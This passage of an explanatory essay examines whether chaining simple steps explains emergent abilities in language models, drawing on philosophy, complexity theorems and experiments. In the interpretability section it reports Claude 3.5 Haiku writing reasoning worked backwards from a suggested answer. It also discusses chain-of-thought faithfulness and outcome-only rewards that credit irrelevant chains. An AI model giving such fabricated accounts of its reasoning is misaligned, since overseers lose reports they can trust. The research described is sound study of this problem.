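# Whether composing simple reasoning steps explains emergent capability in AI systems

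## What does it mean to explain an ability by simple steps?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and current models can solve problems in arithmetic, programming and mathematics. One explanation is composition, in which the model combines many small, easy steps to reach a result that none of them could reach alone. Philosophers and mathematicians had this idea long before electronic computers existed, and a school exercise can illustrate it.

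*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. In the paper's first example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Anyone who knows the multiplication tables can do each step, but the answer to the whole problem is less obvious, and the language models of 2021 often got such problems wrong.

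An elementary step is a small operation that a system can do reliably by itself, such as a deduction, an addition or a move in a puzzle. Composition means using the output of one step or skill as the input of another, as when the 8 from the first line goes into the second, or using several skills together on one task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives even smaller examples. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model has to make the "-ing" form and put it in capitals. To turn "hola" into "olleh", it has to translate the Spanish word into English and then spell the result backwards.

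What counts as elementary depends on the system. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often got arithmetic wrong, so they supplied a calculator. Without it, 12 × 8 was hardly an elementary step for those models. The parts can also be hard to identify. Unlike the words in a sentence, the skills behind a piece of reasoning are often hidden, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out, and it is difficult to state exactly what they are or how they interact. Two researchers could divide the same ability into different lists of skills, and both lists could be defensible.

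To explain an ability, we need to show how its steps are organised as well as list them. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, held that one can explain a capacity by breaking it down into other capacities, provided that exercising those in some organised way, which a flow chart could specify, amounts to exercising the original one. In his example, an assembly line can make its product because each worker or machine can do its own task, and because the tasks, done in a certain order, yield the product. Beth's problem has the same structure. The numbers 4, 2, 12 and 16 allow many other correct sums, including 4 + 16 = 20, which doesn't help here. An explanation of how someone solves the problem has to cover the choice of 12 × 8 over 4 + 16 as well as the ability to multiply.

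### Where the idea comes from

Descartes gave the idea its classic form in *A Discourse on Method*, first published in 1637. He set himself four rules: accept only what he clearly knew to be true, divide every difficulty into as many parts as possible, proceed in order from the simplest matters to the more complex, and check that he had omitted nothing. His model was geometry, where "long chains of simple and easy reasonings" lead to the hardest demonstrations. He also described composition in his own studies, where each truth he found became a rule for finding later ones.

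Leibniz thought the advice was incomplete. In *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2016), Couturat quotes Leibniz's complaint that the Cartesians told people to divide a problem without teaching them how, and that "there are some divisions that confuse more than they clarify." For example, sorting the 16 people in Beth's problem into families divides the problem into parts but doesn't help solve it.

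Three centuries after Descartes, Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, applied the same treatment to calculation. The "computer" in his paper is a person with a pencil and squared paper, whose work Turing split into operations "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided." At any moment the person sees a limited number of squares and is in one of a finite number of states of mind. A single operation changes at most one symbol, or moves the person's attention to a nearby square, and may change the state of mind. Even multiplying 12 by 8 takes several of these operations. A machine can copy each operation, so it can carry out the whole calculation.

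Two details in Turing's paper are especially relevant to language models. To avoid talking about states of mind, he imagined a person who does only one step per sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note, so that everything needed to continue is on paper. He also distinguished machines whose every move follows from their current state from "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator picks an option. Turing associated choice machines with axiomatic systems, in which the rules permit many deductions at each point without selecting one. He noted that an automatic machine could do without the operator by trying the possible sequences of choices one after another. This works in principle, but it leaves open how long the search would take.

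Descartes and Turing were concerned with how to carry out a piece of reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, asked what a mind must be like if it can have thoughts it never had before. A finite mind can apparently entertain an unlimited number of thoughts, which they took as a sign that it builds complex thoughts out of parts. Their second argument does not depend on that number being unlimited. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, because they could learn each entry separately. The natural explanation for why real speakers understand both is that the two sentences consist of the same parts in different positions.

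Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed this argument against neural networks, the family of systems to which language models belong. They held that a network of simple units with weighted connections could at most be the machinery on which a symbol-combining mind runs. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had made many attempts to build structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The phrase book is still a useful contrast for AI, whoever was right about the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people learn vocabulary one word at a time. A system might have the parts without being able to recombine them.

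### How a language model produces steps

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its basic training adjusts these parameters so that the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This resembles Turing's example of a person calculating with notes. Once the model has written "96 cookies", those words are part of the input for every later token, so the model can use them when it divides by 16. The resemblance is loose, because Turing's person does one tiny operation between notes, while a model does an enormous amount of arithmetic for every token.

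A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got existing models to write such chains without further training. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight example problems, each with its reasoning written out, before the new question. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. On problems that needed a single operation, the gain was very small or negative. One would expect this pattern if writing helps by letting the model combine steps, although there could be other explanations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), later practice replaced the worked examples with a plain instruction to reason step by step.

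Developers can train a model to write out its reasoning in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on worked examples, which it learns to imitate. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own solutions and training rewards those that succeed. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) attributes more coherent chains of reasoning to a version of this method that uses problems with checkable answers.

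The two methods give a model different opportunities to learn composition. Fine-tuning on Beth's problem shows the model all three lines in the right order. In reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer, the model has to come up with its own chain that ends in 6. Any such chain earns the reward, including "4 + 2 = 6", which is correct arithmetic but unrelated to the question. Cobbe and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a second model to judge solutions. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so some with flawed reasoning counted as correct.

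An emergent capability is an ability that smaller or earlier models lack and larger or later ones have, and it often seems to arrive suddenly. This extends the definition that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave for size alone, under which the ability could not have been predicted by extending the trend among smaller models. GPT-3's score on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication was close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, then jumped at 13 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting was also emergent in this sense, since it began to help only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters.

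Composition is an appealing explanation of such jumps because smaller models may already have the parts that only the larger model can combine. In their survey of emergence, Wei and colleagues offered few explanations, but one was similar: a task that takes a given number of sequential steps might need a network whose number of layers grows at least in proportion. Writing the steps down may relax that requirement, and researchers have proved results about how much computing power it adds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether the jumps are real or an effect of scoring.

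### Four claims

Someone who thinks that composition explains what AI systems can do may have any of four claims in mind:

1. A chain of simple steps can produce complex reasoning (the possibility claim).
2. Current systems get their abilities this way (the mechanism claim).
3. Knowing the parts lets one predict the whole (the prediction claim).
4. Enough parts would give general competence (the generality claim).

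Beth's problem shows that the possibility claim is true for problems of its size, because three easy steps that anyone can check lead to an answer that is not obvious from the question. But it doesn't show how any particular system solves the problem.

Suppose a model answers 6. It may have worked through the three lines, memorised the answer from its training data, or added the first two numbers in the problem. Changing the numbers would help to tell these apart. With five batches and ten people, the right answer is 12, adding the first two numbers gives 7, and a memorised answer is still 6. If the model turned out to be adding the first two numbers, the mechanism claim would be false of it, but the three-line solution would still be correct.

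A written chain of reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than the answer alone, but it isn't proof. In their chain-of-thought study, Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached the right answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. This doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answers, and the paper leaves open what computation inside the model supports that reasoning.

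The prediction claim can fail even when the mechanism claim holds. A model that passes separate tests on 4 × 2, 12 × 8 and 96 ÷ 16 can still get Beth's problem wrong by stopping at 96, or by multiplying by 16 where it should divide, even if all its arithmetic is correct. This kind of failure seems to be common. Cobbe and colleagues found that the main difficulty of GSM8K lies in both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. When Wei and colleagues examined 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers, 46% of the chains were nearly right, with a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence, which a test of the multiplication tables would have done little to predict.

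A defender of the prediction claim could reply that reading the question and choosing the operation are also parts, and that the list was too short. This is fair, but it adds what Cummins called organisation to the list, and someone must then find a way to test organisation separately from the whole task. Training may pose the same difficulty. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) concludes from its experiments that knowing the individual parts is "necessary but not sufficient", and that models must also encounter the parts in combination before they can recombine them in new and deeper ways.

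Beth's problem gives the least support to the generality claim. A system that can organise steps will solve more word problems if fractions and percentages are added to its list. But GSM8K requires no concepts beyond early algebra, and each of its problems states the question and is known to have a short solution. Success there is weak evidence about problems where nobody knows which steps would help, or whether the available steps are the right ones. Descartes moved in a single sentence from the geometers' proofs to everything that human beings can know. His condition was that one keeps to the order necessary for deducing one truth from another, but finding that order is often the hard part. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* more cautiously calls compositional reasoning "a prerequisite for general intelligence", which would be true even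 if general intelligence also required many other things.

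## What can a chain of simple steps compute and learn in principle?

Beth's problem needs three steps, and the possibility claim is easy to accept for chains that short. What a long chain can compute depends on the machine that runs it. Almost all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Researchers have proved theorems about what a transformer can compute when it answers immediately and when it writes intermediate steps first.

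A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, which each layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each list separately. A layer updates all the tokens at the same time, so one token's update can't use the result of another's in the same layer. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can complete. A longer input adds parallel work but no layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that each token the model writes goes back in as new input and passes through all the layers again, so T written tokens allow about T rounds of sequential work.

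### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps, each given as a pair of positions. The task is to give the final order. A model that writes down the current order after each swap would produce the right-hand column below.

| Swap positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
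| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |
| 1 and 4 | A B D E C |
| 3 and 5 | A B C E D |
| 2 and 4 | A E C B D |

To write any row, the model needs only the row above and the next swap. A small, fixed number of layers is enough for this simple step. A list ten times as long takes ten times as many rows but no extra layers.

If the model has to answer as soon as it has read the list, it could do one swap per layer, but then a model with 50 layers would manage only about 50 swaps. It could handle more by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps in the table, taken together, move the first object to third place and the next two objects up by one. The model can work out the combined effect of every neighbouring pair at once, which turns eight swaps into four rearrangements. A second round turns those four into two, and a third leaves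 one. At this rate, 20 rounds cover about a million swaps. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so some lists will be too long for any fixed number of layers.

Some questions about the same list have a shortcut. Whether the number of swaps is odd or even doesn't depend on their order, so the model can count them all at once if its internal numbers have enough digits. Mathematicians also know shortcuts for tracking four objects, but nobody knows one for five, and the usual conjecture is that none exists.

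Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of this task that used random rearrangements of the five objects instead of single swaps. In one condition, each training example included a written chain giving the current order after every rearrangement. With this chain, even shallow transformers solved the task. To test whether the chain helped only by giving the model more information to learn from, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the model had to predict the same partial results during training but could not read them back as input. Accuracy in that condition mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects. On addition modulo 7, which has a parallel shortcut, shallow models succeeded without a chain when the input was not too long.

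This is good evidence that reading the steps back matters, at least for small networks that receive a correct chain for every training example. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the theorems concern lists that grow without limit, and a model with a hundred layers could in principle handle any list of practical length by pairing. If such a model failed on a list of 200 swaps, it would probably be because it had not learned to pair.

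### What longer chains add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much a transformer gains from written steps as the length of the input, n, increases. Chains whose length grows only with the logarithm of n add little or nothing. A chain about as long as the input is enough for the five-object task, and for any other task that a system with a fixed number of possible states can do by reading its input one item at a time. If the chain's length may grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that also grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

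Merrill and Sabharwal credit an earlier paper by Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Li and colleagues describe the same paper as covering one of the hardest problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Both later papers replaced these particular cases with general theorems.

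The exact statements use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Some are defined using circuits, networks of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. In the circuit classes below, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, with gates that take any number of inputs.
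- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, as it does in the pairing method.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory proportional to the logarithm of n.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of operations that grows as a fixed power of n.

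In these terms, Merrill and Sabharwal's results, including an earlier one of theirs for the case with no steps, are as follows.

| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L |
| Proportional to n | Every task with a fixed number of states, but nothing that needs memory beyond an amount proportional to n |
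| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The five-object task matters here because Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. Any such rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so lists of swaps are just as hard. If a transformer of fixed depth could track five objects through lists of every length without writing anything down, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, but nobody had proved it as of August 2026, so this limit on transformers is conditional.

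The positive results have constructive proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's moves. To recover what is on the tape, the transformer has to find the right earlier token, so they designed a way for attention to look up a token by exact numerical match.

Li and colleagues have a transformer simulate a circuit. For each position in the text, the transformer stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values feed it. Attention fetches those values, the small network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as its next token. T written tokens can therefore compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Chains of polynomial length (a fixed power of the input length n) can solve the problems in P/poly, a class slightly larger than P because it allows a different transformer for each input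 length.

They also explain why very short chains add so little computational power. A chain of log n binary tokens has only about n possible contents. A parallel machine could get the same result without the chain by trying all of them at once and keeping the one in which every token is the one the model would have written.

The exact results depend on the assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers increase slowly with the length of the text, and their constructions use idealised attention and slightly change how the network rescales its numbers. Li and colleagues assume fixed precision. A transformer that answers at once can then only solve problems in AC⁰, so it can't tell whether the number of swaps in a long enough list is odd or even. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

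*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) still summarises the effect of chain of thought by these two sets of theorems, while *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) warns that such results are sensitive to the type of attention, the precision and the positional encoding. The latter paper also proves that some models that mix attention with another kind of layer can use shorter chains.

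This is about as strong a result as one could hope for on the possibility claim. Steps that are each trivial for a transformer can add up to any computation in P, including some that a transformer cannot do in a single pass if standard conjectures hold. But the chain may need to be very long. For an input of n = 10,000 tokens, a chain of length n² would mean writing 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that polynomially many passes through a large transformer are probably intractable in practice.

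### Why steps help a model that learned from fragments

These theorems all show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't explain why writing steps should help a model trained on ordinary text. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that it helps because of how training data is organised. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about France may not mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has often seen instead of one it has rarely seen.

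One theorem covers a simple case in which the world is a chain of variables, each depending directly on the previous one, and the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. The training objective rewards a good fit to the data but also pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. Under this objective, the best model's estimates for neighbours fall between the true probability and the uniform guess, and its estimates for variables that never appeared together in training are just the uniform guess.

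For example, three yes/no variables A, B and C might form a chain in which each has a 90% chance of matching the one before. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is also "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the pull towards uniformity has reduced the model's estimate for neighbours from 0.9 to 0.8, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.14 too low. The direct answer is 0.5, which is 0.32 too low. Prystawski and colleagues call the difference between the two errors the reasoning gap, and proved that it exists for every pair of non-neighbouring variables in the chain. In this example, the advantage of going step by step shrinks with each extra link but never disappears.

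The experiment used more complicated worlds, each with 100 yes/no variables connected at random. Prystawski and colleagues trained a small language model on a million samples from each of ten such worlds. In the local condition, each sample covered only a cluster of closely connected variables. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables, never included both variables of a pair in the same sample, and then tested whether the model could estimate one from the other.

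After local training, the model did significantly better when it first generated values for intermediate variables, whether the researchers or the model chose them. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. The model's own steps gave no substantial gain when each training sample contained nearly all the variables. Training on clusters taken from the map of a different world didn't work either, because the variables in each sample were then largely unrelated and the model had no reliable steps to combine.

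With step-by-step reasoning, the locally trained model closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly everything, including the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction. For pairs that did appear together in the local samples, direct prediction was almost perfect, so reasoning steps were unnecessary.

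The experiment clearly shows how a model could combine facts it never saw together. But the researchers selected worlds with strong dependencies, since weak ones would have left little for reasoning to recover. The yes/no variables are also much simpler than the contents of real documents. How often real training data has the right kind of overlap is still unknown.

### Learning one step at a time

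Prystawski and colleagues studied facts that a model can connect. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied rules that a model must infer from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. They proved that a transformer can efficiently learn a task that divides into a fixed number of steps if each step is efficiently learnable from examples. The number of examples required depends on the hardest step, however complicated the whole task is.

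Yang and colleagues' main example is parity. Each training example shows ten bits and an answer that depends on a secret subset of them. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. They proved that, when the strings are long enough, a certain type of learner can't learn this task from examples that show only the input and the answer, however many it sees. It succeeds if each example also includes an intermediate line that copies the relevant bits and blanks out the rest.

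"Unlearnable" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem covers only learners that put adjustable weights on a fixed set of features. Someone who treated each example as an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 could solve for the subset from a few dozen examples, without any intermediate line. The intermediate line also provides the hard part of the answer, since its blanks show which bits are irrelevant.

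Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with 100 examples per function. When four of the ten bits mattered, its success rate was 54% without the intermediate line, close to guessing, and 94% with it. When all ten bits mattered, the rate was 51% without the line and 50% with it. In that case the line only copies the input, so the hard step remains. These results fit the theorem, but they also mean the benefit depends on someone having found a good place to divide the task.

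A second experiment shows more clearly how much the hardest step matters. Yang and colleagues built functions out of elementary arithmetic operations on two numbers, and varied how many operations they merged into a single unexplained step. GPT-4o's success rate was 97% for functions with one operation and 56% for functions with eight operations, all written out separately. With just two operations merged into one step, it was 35%, so two merged operations were harder to learn than eight separate ones. The fall from 97% to 56% shows that extra steps also lower the success rate, an effect the theorem leaves out by holding the number of steps fixed. Yang and colleagues warn that errors can build up exponentially as a chain gets longer.

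If long chains are hard to learn, a learner could try to avoid studying them whole. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a model which concentrates on the problems it currently gets wrong can learn from exponentially fewer worked demonstrations than one that doesn't choose its problems. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the same group let the learner make shorter problems out of long ones.

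Their setting includes the five-object task. Each input changes a system's state by a fixed rule, and the learner has to predict the state after T inputs without knowing the rule. The learner can ask a teacher for the state at any point, and each request counts as one label. In the worst case, the number of labels needed is proportional to T, whether the learner studies complete chains or sees only final states.

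The alternative is to cut the long computation into blocks, ask only for the states at the boundaries, learn to solve single blocks, and then run the blocks in sequence. Each block must then be solved very accurately. To guarantee that a computation of 100 blocks comes out right at least three quarters of the time, the error rate per block must be no more than 1 in 400. Training one model to that standard could cancel the benefit of working on shorter problems. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with boosting, which trains several less accurate models in turn, each concentrating on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. With one level of cutting, the number of labels grows roughly with the square root of T, the length of the computation, so a computation 100 times as long needs about ten times as many labels. When the learner repeatedly cuts the blocks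 into smaller ones, the number of labels grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

The version for reinforcement learning addresses a familiar problem with rewarding final answers, which is that a model rarely gets them right on long tasks. If a model gets a block of ten swaps right half the time, it will get all ten blocks in a list of 100 swaps right only about once in 1,024 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that their method requires only that the model have a reasonable chance of success on the short blocks. Training then extends this competence to the full length.

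These large savings depend on the current state containing everything relevant about the past, the rule being the same at every step, and a checker being able to confirm the state at the end of any block. A list of swaps meets all three conditions. A mathematical proof may not, because a line near the end may depend on a definition from the first page, and it may be hard to tell whether a half-finished argument is on the right track. Rajaraman and colleagues describe two of their simplifications as fairly strong, namely that each step depends only on the current state and that there is no randomness.

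### Whether training finds the chain

Ordinary training may not find a suitable chain even when one exists. Merrill and Sabharwal set the parameters of their transformers by mathematical construction, and Li and colleagues wrote the chains for their experiments by hand. Yang and colleagues, who also designed their intermediate steps, say it remains unclear from case to case whether real language models will succeed, because this depends on the training data and the optimisation. Some theorems cover training itself, such as those in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), but for large models researchers mostly have to rely on experiments.

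Prystawski and colleagues let their models choose their own intermediate variables. After local training, 70% of the models' chains included enough variables to account for the whole connection between the two variables in question, compared with 34% after training on the wrong clusters. The architecture was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the data.

A model can also have learned a chain of steps but not write it out when it needs to. It might track 500 swaps correctly when asked to list the order after each one, but when asked only for the final order, it might answer immediately and be limited to the computation its layers can do. Even when the model writes the steps, swap-tracking is unusually easy because each row of the table leaves only one correct next row, whereas Beth's problem also requires choosing among correct calculations.

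## Do the written steps do the work?

A model that writes all three lines of Beth's problem and then answers 6 could have reached that answer in several ways. It may have used the written steps to compute it, writing 96, reading it back and dividing it by 16. Or it may have worked out the 6 before writing anything, so that the lines only describe that calculation, accurately or not. The writing and the internal calculation may also be partly independent. For instance, the model might read back the 96 but also have a good guess at the answer from similar problems in its training data.

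One way to tell these apart is to change the chain. If someone replaces 96 with 80 and lets the model continue, an answer of 5 suggests the model is using the text. An answer of 6 is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the line or reread the question and corrected the mistake.

The written steps clearly matter for small networks tracking five objects, since Li and colleagues' models mostly failed when they could not read their partial results back. The evidence for large models is more mixed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) took chains written by a model from the AI company Anthropic and cut them short, reworded them or inserted mistakes. The model's answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others. Larger models depended on it less on most tasks, plausibly because they can do more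 of the reasoning internally and no longer need the chain for easy questions.

### Two steps inside the network

What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas? Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model can reply with the single word "Austin". Early layers could turn "Dallas" into an internal representation of Texas, and later layers could use that to look up the capital. This only works if the layers are in the right order. If the network stores the link between Texas and Austin in layers that come before the one where Texas appears, the second lookup is too late. Writing "Texas" removes this problem, because the word then passes through every layer from the start. (Written steps also add computing power, but two lookups hardly need it.)

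*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked for the unwritten step inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that roughly correspond to concepts, and traced how some features activated others. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" the likely next word. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

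This is much better evidence than the right answer alone, because the intermediate result existed and changing it changed the answer as it would in a two-step process. But the researchers also found a weaker path directly from Dallas to Austin, so composition and a memorised association both contributed to the answer. They also reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

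Researchers used the same method to check written reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and the prompt included a suggested answer of 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine. It wrote a value that would lead to 4, and the trace showed that it had reached this value by working backwards from the suggestion. On a similar problem with an easy square root, the model's internal calculation matched the written one.

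Older models often failed to combine facts internally. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) tested models on two-step questions whose parts they could answer separately, and measured how often they still got the combined question wrong. This share, called the compositionality gap, was about 40% for GPT-3 models and didn't shrink as the models got larger. Larger models recalled more facts, but their ability to combine facts did not improve any faster than their recall.

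A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can skip the year. They therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. A general ability to combine facts would not depend this much on the type of intermediate answer.

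Another way to exclude memorised answers is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but they could combine an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, with something they already knew about that language. No training text could have contained the combined fact, so this result shows that models can compose facts internally. The difference between the two cases also suggests that composition depends on how, and perhaps where, the network stored each fact.

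In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested how many steps more recent models can manage when they have to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. His questions combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any text. One asks, "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got 60% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model he evaluated was at or near chance.

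Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning directly, and he thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text he couldn't see. Even so, the trend across models indicates that language models can compose facts without writing out the steps.

The main difficulty in multi-step questions may be recalling a fact from memory and immediately using it to recall another, which seems to be harder than following a chain of references. When Greenblatt supplied tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. With the tables, each step only required finding a matching entry.

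He also added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions (the scores above include this filler). The numbers contain no information about the question and add no layers to the model, so the gain must come from extra parallel computation. This complicates the usual evidence for written reasoning, because if a model does better with 300 extra tokens of explanation than with none, some of the benefit could come from the extra tokens regardless of their content. A fair comparison would test the explanation against filler of the same length.

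### How written steps shape the network

Writing out the steps during training can produce the internal computation that has so far looked like an alternative to them. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model learned single facts, each linking two entities, and some two-step facts built from them. One version learned to give only the final entity, while another learned to write the intermediate entity first, as in "Texas, Austin".

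They then read off what each version would have produced if it had stopped at a given layer, and altered internal values to see which ones affected the answer. Training on written steps had built a circuit with two stages, one for each step. The intermediate entity was readable at layer 3 in the version trained on written steps, compared with layer 5 in the version that gave only final answers. This leaves more of the network's eight layers for the second lookup.

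The version trained on written steps also did much better on new combinations of relations, but it still wrote the intermediate entity before its answer and could read it back. The experiment therefore shows that written steps can organise what happens inside the network, not that the model could have stopped writing them. The network was also tiny and had one token per entity, which makes the stages much easier to find than in a commercial model.

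To see what happens when the examples leave steps out, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, compared three kinds of written chain on arithmetic problems in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the task is to start with 5, add 7, multiply by 3, subtract 4 and multiply by 2. With two operations per step, the chains would look roughly like this.

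| Type of chain | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Composed | (5 + 7) × 3 = 13, then (13 − 4) × 2 = 18 |
| Implicit | × 3 gives 13, then × 2 gives 18 |

A composed chain lists every operation but omits the intermediate values, while an implicit chain also omits some of the operations. Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations, and tested them on problems with 32 to 104. Models of every size needed more training to reach the same accuracy when the chains packed more operations into each step. The same was true when the researchers compressed the solutions to real mathematics problems.

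The kind of compression also mattered. Going over the same 6,000 examples 64 times, instead of once, helped models trained on composed chains but made those trained on implicit chains worse on longer problems. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models trained on implicit chains tended to memorise. This makes sense, because when an example hides an operation, training does less to teach the operation and more to reinforce whatever happens to predict the result.

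Their most informative test used problems with an odd number of operations. Models fine-tuned only on pairs of operations could solve long problems with an even number, but did little better than chance when one operation was left over. If a model calculated (5 + 7) × 3 by first finding 12 and then multiplying, it should be able to stop at 12. The failure suggests that the models had learned each pair as a single unit. A less interesting possibility is that they could do a single operation all along, and fine-tuning only gave them a rigid habit of writing in pairs.

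Reinforcement learning removed the limitation. Matsutani and colleagues rewarded right answers on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, without showing the models any single-operation steps. The models then learned to solve many problems with odd numbers of operations between 25 and 103. Either the individual operations were still available inside the network or the models could rediscover them quickly. The researchers can't fully determine which, because they measured answers and written text but did not trace the calculation within a step.

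### Harder problems without written steps

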